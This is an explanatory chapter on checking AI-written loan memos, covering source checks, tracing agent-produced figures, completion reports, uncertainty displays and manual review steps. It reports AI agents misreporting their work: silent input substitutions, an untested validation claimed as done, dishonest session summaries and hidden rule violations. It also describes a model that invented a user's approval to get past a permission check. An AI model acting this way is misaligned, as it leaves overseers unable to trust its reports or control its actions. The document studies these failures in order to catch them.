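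False flags also take up people's time. Suppose four of the memo's 60 claims have no basis in the file. At the average rates from Demir and Canbaz's test, the judge would flag 3.4 of those four and wrongly flag 1.2 of the 56 sound claims, which a loan officer can easily handle. False flags were much more common in the legal search, where about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Opus 4.8 got only about a quarter of its flags wrong, but it found 62.8% of the faults, while GPT-5 found 84.4%.

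Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several judges, since all seven models misjudged only eight of their 3,396 claims. But at least four of the seven got 158 claims (4.7%) wrong, so a simple majority vote would do worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which got about 3% wrong. One good judge is probably better than several of mixed quality. If the bank can't check everything, it should start with the claims that could change the decision, so it should check the debt figure before the year Brennock was founded. Figures that the tool calculated itself need a different check, because no document contains them.

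### The citation that looks right

A wrong claim with a citation can do more harm than one without, because the citation makes it look as if somebody has checked the claim. If the memo linked its 640,000 to the 2025 accounts, the link would open a real document about Brennock's debts, and a reader who glanced at the heading would notice nothing wrong. Readers may not open such links at all.

The tool should therefore add a link only after the claim has passed the test, and the link should lead to the relevant passage, not to the top of a 60-page file. *CliniCARE-Bench* scores separately whether a cited record exists and whether it supports the claim. The memo should also label these two results separately, because most people will take a green tick that means only "quotation found" to mean "claim confirmed".

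A document can also be wrong. Brennock's managers wrote the management letter, and they want a loan. The tool can confirm that the letter contains the claim about 60 days, but not that the claim is true. The memo should read "according to management, most customers pay within 60 days", so that the credit committee knows the claim comes from management.

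## Tracing figures and work the AI produced itself

Suppose Brennock's accountant has sent the missing statement, which puts operating cash flow for 2025 at 236,000. The loan officer now wants a projection for 2026, and no document in the file contains one. To produce it, the tool has to work as an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps. It opens files, writes a program, runs it several times and reports on its own work. The evidence for its answer is in the files it created, which the loan officer will probably never open.

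She asks for two cases. In the base case, customers pay as promptly as in 2025, and in the late case they take eight days longer on average. The agent reports:

> I took 2026 sales from Brennock's order book, deducted tax and validated the method on 2025. Cash flow covers repayments 1.37 times in the base case and 1.11 times if customers pay late.

Almost everything in this report is unreliable:

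- The order book needed a password, so the program silently used 2025 sales of 3,650,000 instead.
- The tax figure of 20,000 is a placeholder. The agent typed it in while testing the program and never replaced it.
- The agent never tested the method on 2025.
- The 1.11 is a real result from the wrong run. It comes from run 3, in which customers paid five days late.

Annual sales of 3,650,000 average 10,000 a day, so each day of delay leaves another 10,000 unpaid at the end of the year. The base case is 260,000. A five-day delay lowers it to 210,000, which is 1.11 times the 190,000 in repayments. The eight-day delay in run 4 lowers it to 180,000, or 0.95 times repayments. Brennock would then be unable to cover its repayments, but the credit committee would read in the memo that it could.

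Placeholders and substitutes are normal in programming. A placeholder for tax lets the agent test the rest of the program, and code that falls back on last year's sales keeps the program from crashing. But when the fallback works, the program may give no error message, so the agent may see nothing in the output to prompt it to mention the substitution.

Models also skip checks in real work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with its Claude Mythos 5 model. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

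### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents' figures go wrong. It uses *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The benchmark's organisers published the agents' working files, so other researchers can look for where each number came from.

An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, assessed the integrity of the 135 papers and passed only 21. OpenAI's agents wrote 17 of those and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote the other four. None of the remaining six agents' papers passed. The count depends on the judge, since a second one was more lenient on a sample of 30 papers.

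Most failures were mismatches between the paper and what the agent had done. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of the checks on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of the checks for results typed straight into the program. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

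Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 figures from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 divided like this:

| Label | Figures |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the result the paper described | 158 |
| In the agent's files, but belonging to something else | 47 |
| Not in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported figures, 47 were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra figures that an automatic checker had approved, and after correcting for this the researchers put the share at 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited its proposed method with the score of the method it was supposed to beat. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was the time a step took, 1.57 seconds.

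Even the six missing figures weren't necessarily fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others as they wrote, without saving them.

This is good evidence that misattribution is a major fault, but the four-in-five share may not hold for other work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention an older benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the inspected cases had "fabricated or invalidated" results. That category doesn't separate invented numbers from real ones in the wrong place. The mix of the two presumably also depends on whether the agent got its program to run, because an agent with no results has nothing to misattribute.

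Searching the agent's files for each reported number is the obvious automatic test, but it accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported figures, depending on the sample. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so almost any value appears somewhere. When the researchers changed figures slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something. A search for 1.11 in Brennock's files would match run 3, so the figure would pass.

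### Checking the words around a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It is ordinary software with no language model in it, and it works in five steps:

1. It collects each figure in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It also records the nearby words, which in a table are the row label, column heading and caption.
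2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their labels. It excludes the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent wrote in prose is no evidence that a program produced it.
3. It finds every result that rounds to the reported figure, ignoring long lists of raw data, and scores how well the words around the two match.
4. It repeats the scoring with *decoys*, which are slightly altered versions of the figure. For 0.4583 there are ten, from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
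5. It certifies the figure if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If *C* is the set of distinct words around the claim and *E* is the set of words labelling the result, the score is

*s* = (words in both) / [√(words in either) × √(words in *C*)]

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the figure. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The human label matched the checker's result in both cases.

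The two tests catch different errors. Requiring a high enough score raised the share of accepted figures that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys didn't raise that share further, but it cut the checker's acceptance rate for deliberately altered figures from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys therefore mainly guard against invented numbers that happen to match something with a plausible label.

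A bank would need to adapt this checker. It ignores whole numbers, because most of those in scientific papers are counts or years, so it would skip the 260,000 and check only the ratios. It might also approve the wrong ratio. The sentence "If customers pay late, cash flow covers repayments 1.11 times" has about eight content words. If the result from run 3 were labelled "run 3 late payment cash flow cover", the label would have seven words, three of them shared with the sentence (late, cash and flow), making twelve distinct words. The score would be 3 / (√12 × √8), or 0.31, which is well above the threshold. The checker would therefore approve a figure from a run with the wrong delay, unless a decoy happened to match something similar.

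The difference would be visible only if the label included "5 days" and the sentence included "8 days". Even then, this score might not fall far enough, so the bank should also strictly require the case and the run to match.

### An uncertified figure may be sound

The checker certified 85 of the 211 figures, and 78 of those 85 were traceable. On papers the researchers set aside until they had fixed the rules, 27 of the 29 certified figures were traceable. The sample included extra approved figures, and after correction for this, the checker certified only 23% of figures.

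People had judged 80 of the other 126 figures traceable, so a bank that treated "not certified" as "false" would reject 80 sound figures to catch 46 bad ones. The checker often missed a sound figure because its sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the match, or because another entry in the files scored higher. The right label for an uncertified figure is "not verified", and a person should check it.

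A language model can help sort these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim and the three best matches from the files. It recognised nearly all the traceable figures, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all 19 of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven of the 53. Of 129 figures that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The bank could accept figures that pass both checks and send the rest to a person, starting with those that both reject.

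The researchers also ran the checker on 99 complete papers. On average, it certified 76% and 63% of the figures from OpenAI's two agents, and 8% to 17% of those from the other seven. Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the LLM judge had rated its integrity almost as high as that of OpenAI's second agent. The judge applied only two or three number checks per paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been careless with the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to judge a memo by its headline figure.

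Two members of the research team produced the human labels and agreed on 94% of the 48 figures they both labelled. A certified figure can still come from a bad experiment. Even if the agent had labelled the late case perfectly, 0.95 would be traceable but would still rest on a placeholder for tax.

### What developers measure

Developers have begun to measure how honestly their models describe their own work. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test from the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

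Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for training tasks in which the final report from Mythos 5.1, a later model, contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that several models shared, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's attempts and 0.59% of the older Opus 4.6's. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

The two sets of figures are so far apart partly because the coding test measures how often a model hides a failure when one occurs, while the classifier's rate covers all attempts, including those where nothing went wrong. If one in ten of the bank's projections involved a failed step and the tool hid 4.6% of those failures, only 0.46% of all projections would have a dishonest report, but one in 22 of the projections with a failure would have one.

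Models also seem to be getting better at avoiding false claims faster than at avoiding omissions. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim that it had finished or verified something when it hadn't, but about as likely as other recent models to fail to disclose bad or lazy work. An agent that used last year's sales and didn't mention the order book would be failing to disclose in this way.

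### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to write a second output, called a confession, after the main answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the confession covers how well the model followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was uncertain about.

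The method depends on scoring the main answer and the confession separately. If a single score covered both, a model that admitted to skipping a check might do worse than one that hid it. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't lower the reward for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line. Unlike someone who calls a real tip line, the model can report itself and still keep the reward it got by misbehaving.

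Confessions leave the incentive to misbehave in place, and OpenAI presents them as a way to expose misconduct, not to prevent it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that during training a model got better at fooling a weak judge with its main answer while its confessions became more accurate. A reader who saw only the answer would have been worse off.

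In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid the violation in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all test cases, so the share of violations it hid must be higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke a rule in half the cases, and 22% if it broke one in a fifth of them.

A confession can also include only problems the model has detected. An agent that wrote the fallback to 2025 sales could report it, but one that confused run 3 with run 4 may report 1.11 as correct without detecting the mistake. Confessions are therefore likely to be more useful for identifying skipped checks and substitutions than for identifying misattribution.

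Later work extends the idea to deliberate sabotage. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved. This training cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%.

The bank can't train its model this way, and a model without that training may not confess as honestly. But the bank can ask for an account of the work in a separate request after the agent has finished the projection. It should also avoid penalising the agent for admitting problems. If the bank's software reran every job until the report listed no problems, it would favour reports that left them out.

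### A completion report for the projection

The account of the work is most useful in a fixed format, which this section calls a *completion report*. It lists every step the loan officer asked for and gives each one of four statuses:

- "Done" means that the step ran as requested and its result is in a named file.
- "Not done" means that the step never ran or didn't finish.
- "Substituted" means that the agent used something other than what the request called for, including a placeholder.
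- "Unverified" means that there is a result, but it depends on a substitute or lacks a check it should have had.

For Brennock's projection, the report would look like this:

| Step | Status | Result or reason | File and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the late case (eight days) | Unverified | 180,000, or 0.95 times repayments; uses substitutes for sales and tax | Results file, run 4 |
| Project the base case | Unverified | 260,000, or 1.37 times repayments; uses the same substitutes | Results file, run 4 |
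| Take 2026 sales from the order book | Substituted | Order book needs a password; used 2025 sales of 3,650,000 | 2025 profit-and-loss statement, page 1; log, run 4 |
| Calculate 2026 tax | Substituted | Used a placeholder of 20,000 | Settings file, run 4 |
| Test the method on 2025 | Not done | No test in the log; the 2024 accounts it needs are in the file | None |
| Read 2025 operating cash flow | Done | 236,000 | 2025 cash-flow statement, page 2 |

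The loan officer can now ask Brennock for the password and have the agent calculate the tax and run the missing test. She can also see how much the tax placeholder matters, since the base case exceeds the repayments by 70,000 and a tax bill above 90,000 would turn that surplus into a shortfall. Until she has the answers, the memo should read "180,000 to 260,000, using 2025 sales and a placeholder for tax", and the ability to repay should stay at "cannot assess".

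The agent shouldn't fill in the whole report itself, because it can invent evidence as well as results. In one case that Anthropic found while monitoring internal use, software required a user's explicit approval before the model could delete a job to free up computing power, and Claude Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation from the user that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but recording evidence with ordinary software is cheap. The software should follow these rules:

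1. Number every run, and save each result with a full label, such as "run 4, payment 8 days late, operating cash flow 2026".
2. Copy figures into the memo from the results file by their labels, so that the agent never retypes them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, although they didn't test it.
3. Mark a step as "not done" if the log has no record of it, whatever the agent writes.
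4. Make every fallback in the program write a line to the log, and list any number typed directly into the program that doesn't come from a document or the request.
5. When an input is substituted, mark every figure that depends on it as "unverified".

The fifth rule prevents a common form of false reassurance. Run 4 finished without an error, so a simpler report would mark both cases as "done" and leave the loan officer to work out that the tax figure affects them.

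These rules can't show whether a step was sound. A log can confirm that a test ran, but a test that compares the program's output with itself will always pass. The agent could also copy the right label for the wrong case, so the memo should print the run and its main setting beside each ratio. A reader who sees "1.11 (run 3, 5 days late)" under a heading for eight days can then spot the mistake without opening a file.

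## Showing gaps and doubt on the screen

The bank's tool now has a record of which lines in Brennock's memo are empty, where each figure came from and which steps the agent skipped. This record helps the loan officer only if she notices it on the screen and can act on it. Designers have six common options: a general disclaimer, a hedge in the text, one confidence score for the whole answer, highlights on doubtful words or claims, links to sources, and a separate list of what is missing. Researchers have tested most of these on readers, and some led people to check less.

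### What the software measures

A disclaimer is the same on every page, but most of the other displays need a signal, meaning a measurement of which parts of the text are doubtful. Two errors in the original memo show how the four common signals differ. The cash flow of 412,000 was invented, and the debt figure of 640,000 came from the wrong year.

Word probabilities are a by-product of how a model writes, and software can turn them into a score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, do this by averaging over the fragments of each word:

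uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

If the model gave "412" a probability of 2% and the "000" after it 98%, the invented cash flow would score 0.86, which is very doubtful. If the model was copying the debt figure from the 2024 balance sheet, it might give "640" 95% and "000" 99%, for a score of 0.03. The score measures how predictable the wording was, so it also marks correct words as doubtful when they have good synonyms.

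Software can also gauge confidence by asking the model whether its claims are true. This works with any model, but the answer is often yes. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on the same texts. When asked whether its own claims were true, Qwen3-14B favoured "True" for 93.8% of them.

A third signal is agreement among repeated answers. The software has the model write the memo again, say 20 times, and counts how many of the new versions support or contradict each claim:

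uncertainty = contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)

The score leaves out versions that don't mention the claim. If 14 of 20 new versions of the memo gave a different cash flow, two gave 412,000 and four left the line blank, the score would be 14/16, or 0.88. But if the model confused the years in 19 of the 20 versions, the wrong debt figure would score only 1/20, or 0.05.

Only a source check, which compares the claim with the documents, would catch both errors:

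| Signal | Invented cash flow, 412,000 | Wrong year's debt, 640,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Doubtful (0.86) | Looks sound (0.03) |
| Model's own estimate | Probably looks sound | Probably looks sound |
| Agreement among 20 repeats | Doubtful (0.88) | Looks sound (0.05) |
| Source check | No support in the file | Contradicted by the 2025 balance sheet |

Models often repeat errors with confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, five people checked 2,000 claims against outside sources. Of the claims where the repeated answers disagreed most (0.8 or above), 87.6% were wrong, compared with 5.8% of those where the answers mostly agreed (below 0.2). However, so many claims fell into the second group that it contained about a quarter of all the errors.

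SPANUQ gives a better signal. It is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts how much repeated answers would disagree. Of the 2,000 claims, 18.6% were wrong. Setting aside the fifth that SPANUQ rated most doubtful lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Choosing that fifth by word probabilities lowered it only to 15.2%, and choosing it by the model's own estimate lowered it only to 16.4%. But SPANUQ needs access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a closed model doesn't have.

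Even the source check can't show whether a document is true, and none of the four signals can mark something that the memo leaves out. If the tool had skipped the line on the managing director's earlier companies, there would be no words to highlight. Finding that gap requires comparing the memo with the list of inputs it needs.

### Disclaimers and hedges

Major AI products already warn that they can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers anyway. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed some participants a general notice that Google attached to its AI answers, which explained how the system works and its pros and cons. On average, the notice made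 no difference to trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it also claimed that good web results reduce hallucinations.

A general disclaimer gives the loan officer nothing to act on, because the same text would appear above a sound memo and one with an invented cash flow.

Hedges can at least vary with the answer. In a preregistered experiment from *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. Those who saw hedges relied less on wrong answers and got more questions right, particularly when the hedge was in the first person. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is uncertainty, but" did.

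Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may be due to chance. The gap between "pretty" and "quite" is less likely to be due to chance, and a model could easily use those two words interchangeably.

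These experiments used short answers to single questions, where a hedge applies to the whole answer. In a 40-line memo, a hedge can mislead. "Operating cash flow was probably about 412,000" reads like a rounded measurement, although nobody measured it. When a figure is missing, the AI should write plainly that it is missing.

### One score, or many

Villavicencio and colleagues used measures from Kim and colleagues to test the effect of showing uncertainty in finer detail. Each of their 192 participants answered eight hard yes/no medical questions while seeing an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw only the answer, and another quarter also saw a bar with one uncertainty score. A third group saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step, and the last group saw improbable words in red. Everyone could open the AI's links or search the web.

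| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was wrong | Opened a link | Searched the web | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 67.4% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 55.1% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 57.3% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

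Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI, when a warning should lower it. The rise was about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people did no better overall. The scores for each step didn't change agreement, but people did less outside checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. One participant who didn't verify said the tool had summarised "all key information".

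None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The questions may have been too hard for checking to help much, since one participant who reported careful web searches still got only half of them right. The scores were also often overconfident.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the signal, because the highlights used word probabilities while the other two displays used the model's own estimates. A second analysis in the paper also gives much lower link-opening rates for the step group, so the direction of that result is more reliable than its size.

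Another problem with a single score is that people respond to it even when it is uninformative. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage. The researchers balanced the eight claims for correct and incorrect verdicts and for high and low certainty, so the percentage should not have indicated whether the AI was right. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

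For Brennock, a score such as "87% confident" would also treat every line as equally important. If 38 lines are sound and two are empty, the memo looks 95% complete, even though one of the empty lines is the cash flow on which the loan decision depends.

### Highlighting claims instead of words

Marks on whole claims are easier to act on than marks on words, because a reader can check a claim. The evidence on how people respond to them is mixed. In Li and Aral's experiment, some readers saw the AI's low-confidence passages highlighted in orange. Others also saw its high-confidence passages highlighted in green. Both versions lowered trust, even the one with green highlights. Readers also clicked less and spent less time on the answer than people who saw no highlights, so lower trust didn't lead to more checking.

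*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) came closer to highlighting unsupported claims. It marked text by how likely it was to be factual, and all six designs it tested raised trust compared with plain text. Trust rose among people who had first doubted the answer and fell among those who had believed it. Readers seem to have adjusted sensibly, but some of the change could be regression to the mean, where extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones.

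The two experiments found opposite effects of marks on trust, and neither measured whether readers caught more errors. No published test appears to have counted the errors people find when claims that failed a source check are highlighted. A source check is a better signal for choosing which claims to mark, but the effect of those marks on readers is still unknown.

Highlighting the supporting facts is riskier. *HoT* (2025) has a model mark the facts from the question that its answer relies on, and warns that the marks may fool users into accepting wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rated how well each mark fitted. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of the marks in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But it gave high ratings to 73.0% of the marks in wrong answers, so most of them would still look convincing.

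### Links and evidence

Source links raise trust in AI answers even when the sources are bad. Li and Aral showed some participants answers with valid references and others answers with broken or invented ones, and both kinds raised trust by about the same amount. People with links did click more and spend longer on the answer, so links encourage some checking, but not enough to expose the bad ones.

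Putting the evidence on the same page may work better than linking to it. Warren and colleagues placed two documents behind boxes that opened with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The comparison is loose because the task differed from the medical questions, where people given the plain answer opened a link for just over half of the questions.

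Fewer people opened all the evidence documents when an AI-written explanation appeared beside them. The share fell from 83% without an explanation to between 55% and 57% with one, depending on whether it explained the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. The explanations made no measurable difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), reprints this experiment alongside work on generating such explanations.

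For Brennock's memo, this favours showing the sentence "Most customers pay within 60 days" itself rather than an AI-written paragraph about why the payment terms are well supported. The screen should also name the document the sentence comes from. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources, and some participants then treated evidence as more credible just because it contained statistics.

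Evidence also has less effect on people who believe they know the answer. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt confident about the topic. A loan officer who has known Brennock's director for ten years might do the same.

### A list of what to check

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested the design closest to a separate list. Their system puts doubtful claims in a panel beside the text, with the most doubtful first. Each entry describes what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. They compared this with a simpler display that used much the same underlying scores to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

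Eighteen people used both displays to check AI-written background material before passing it to a teammate. They could check only five statements each time, as someone short of time might.

| Result | Labels on sentences | Ranked panel |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgments about the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
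| Quality of the note for the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgments could be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Almost every statement that people checked when they had the panel contained an error, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the statements they checked. The panel was good at directing people to errors, but less clearly helpful for judging the statements correctly. The study was also small, its participants were students and other young adults, and the panel listed doubtful claims, not missing information.

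Several participants found the panel's explanations too long. One mostly wanted to know why the system had flagged a problem. An entry for a missing item can be even shorter, since it needs only the item, why it matters and where to get it.

### When unmarked text looks checked

Marking some of the text also affects how people read the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may reasonably infer that the unmarked part of a response has passed a check when it hasn't. The danger is greatest for errors that a model repeats with confidence, because they get the lowest uncertainty scores and so aren't marked. The researchers recommend that interfaces make clear that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and avoid visual conventions that suggest it does.

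One participant in Mei and colleagues' study admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said that an error in an unmarked sentence would certainly have gone unchecked. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems that the system had missed. These are interview comments, so they don't show how many errors people overlooked.

### The memo's screen, twice

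Suppose the tool shows the original, faulty memo with highlights based on word probabilities. Bold type stands for orange here:

> Brennock can **comfortably** repay the loan. Operating cash flow in 2025 was **412,000**, more than twice the 190,000 due in repayments. Bank debt was 640,000 at the end of the year. Customers pay **promptly**, within 60 days, and the managing director has no previous insolvencies.

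Two of the three marks are on words that the model could easily have replaced with others. The third is on the invented cash flow. This mark is useful, but it suggests the figure might be slightly off. The screen doesn't show that the file has no cash-flow statement. The wrong debt figure, the missing "most" and the unsupported claim about the director have no marks and look sound. The recommendation comes first, so the loan officer reads it before she reaches any reason for doubt.

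The second screen uses the list of inputs and the source check instead:

> **Two items are missing, and I can't make a recommendation yet.** The first is Brennock's 2025 cash-flow statement. Brennock needs at least 190,000 in operating cash flow to cover its repayments, and I can't assess its ability to repay. The next step is to request the statement from Brennock's accountant. The file also has no documents on the managing director's earlier companies, which would require a search of the insolvency register. I have assumed that all amounts are in euros because the accounts name no currency.

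| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, 2025 | | Missing (item 1) |
| Bank debt, end of 2025 | 810,000 | Matches 2025 balance sheet |
| Payment terms | Most customers pay within 60 days | Management's statement, not confirmed |
| Director's previous insolvencies | Not known | Missing (item 2) |
| Year founded | 2009 | Not checked |

Every line has a status, even if nobody has checked it, so readers can't mistake a blank for approval. Clicking a status opens the passage it is based on. The statuses come from records kept by ordinary software, not from the model.

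### How much of this has been tested

Experiments support some of the second screen. Mei and colleagues' results favour a ranked list over labels scattered through the text, at least for guiding what people check. Warren and colleagues' results favour showing the evidence without an AI-written explanation beside it. Li and Aral's results are a good reason to withhold links that haven't passed a check. The case against a single confidence score rests on two experiments in which the score either failed to improve accuracy or influenced people without being informative.

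The missing-items box rests on reasoning, since no experiment described here tested a list of missing information or compared a box above the conclusion with one below it. The box goes first because a gap in the cash flow changes what the conclusion can be, and a reader who has already seen "approve" may treat the gap as minor. Labelling every line is a response to Zhang and colleagues' warning, but nobody seems to have measured whether it works, and readers might stop noticing the labels when there are 40 of them.

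The box could fail in the same way. If it lists 15 items on every memo, most of them trivial or wrong, the loan officer will learn to scroll past it. So it should list only gaps that could change the decision, with the rest marked on their own lines. The bank could also require her to respond to each item before she continues, though that is part of designing the review.

Statuses written as words are also more likely than colours to remain when text is copied. When the loan officer pastes the memo into an email to the credit committee, orange highlights and pop-up notes may disappear, leaving 412,000 looking like any other number. The word "Missing" will still be there, provided that the software copies the status along with the figure.

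## Checking a draft for invented figures, step by step

A good screen directs the loan officer to the doubtful lines, but she signs the whole memo, including the lines that look fine. Many people who sign AI-assisted documents have no such screen. They get a finished draft, perhaps pasted from a chatbot, and have to find the faults themselves. They can work through seven steps:

1. List every figure, quotation and source in the draft, along with factual claims that contain no number.
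2. Confirm that each source exists.
3. Open each source and find the figure or quotation.
4. Check that the unit, period and subject match the draft.
5. Recompute every total, percentage and ratio.
6. Look for information that should be in the draft but isn't.
7. Record who checked each item, when, and where they found it.

Here is what the steps reveal in the first Brennock memo, in which the tool had completed every line:

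| Entry in the memo | What the loan officer finds | Step | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, 2025: 412,000 | No document contains this figure | 3 | Deletes it and requests the statement |
| Bank debt, end of 2025: 640,000 | The figure is on the 2024 balance sheet | 4 | Replaces it with 810,000 |
| Customers pay within 60 days | The management letter has "Most customers" | 3 | Restores "most" |
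| No previous insolvencies | The claim has no source | 2 | Writes "not known" |
| Euro signs | The accounts name no currency | 4 | Asks Brennock |

### Where each step can go wrong

The list in step 1 should include labels and column headings, because these are claims too. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a database of AI failures that included a Nebraska case about two fictitious citations. The entry accurately reported that the lawyer denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court never established where the citations came from. But the column for the AI system still read "generative artificial intelligence".

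In step 2, the reviewer has to get the source from somewhere other than the AI. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such incidents, ChatGPT had generated the copies too.

If a quotation fails step 3, the reviewer has to check the statement itself and delete it if nothing supports it. Removing the quotation marks isn't enough. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

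Reading only the headline of a source is also risky. A November 2026 article is titled *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations*, but according to its text, an investigator had flagged 15 citations in that report and 16 in two other papers. Some of the 31 referred to real publications but gave incorrect details.

Recomputing the figures in step 5 checks the arithmetic but not the inputs. If the memo gives cash flow as 2.17 times the repayments, the loan officer can divide 412,000 by 190,000 and get 2.17, but the ratio is still worthless because the cash flow figure of 412,000 is invented.

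Step 6 works best if, before reading the draft, she writes down what a lending memo needs. If every line of the draft is complete, she has little reason to think of anything it omits. For instance, Brennock's 2025 accounts are unsigned, and the first memo doesn't mention that.

The record in step 7 can have one row per item, such as "bank debt, 810,000; 2025 balance sheet, page 1; checked by the loan officer, 4 December". Any later change to the draft needs a new check. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that in June 2026 lawyers for a campaign group filed a corrected brief after being caught citing fake cases, and the corrected brief contained more fake cases.

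### What software can take over

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the items | Extracts numbers, quotations and citations | Adds claims that have no number |
| 2. Confirm the source | Looks up titles, authors and case numbers | Traces vague citations and sources that aren't online |
| 3. Find the figure | Searches the source and displays the passage | Decides whether the passage supports the claim |
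| 4. Unit, period, subject | Flags mismatched years and currencies if both are labelled | Recognises when the same word means two things |
| 5. Recompute | Does all the arithmetic | Decides which formula the text calls for |
| 6. Find omissions | Compares the draft with a list of required items | Writes the list and adds what this case needs |
| 7. Record | Saves the page, time and result | Signs |

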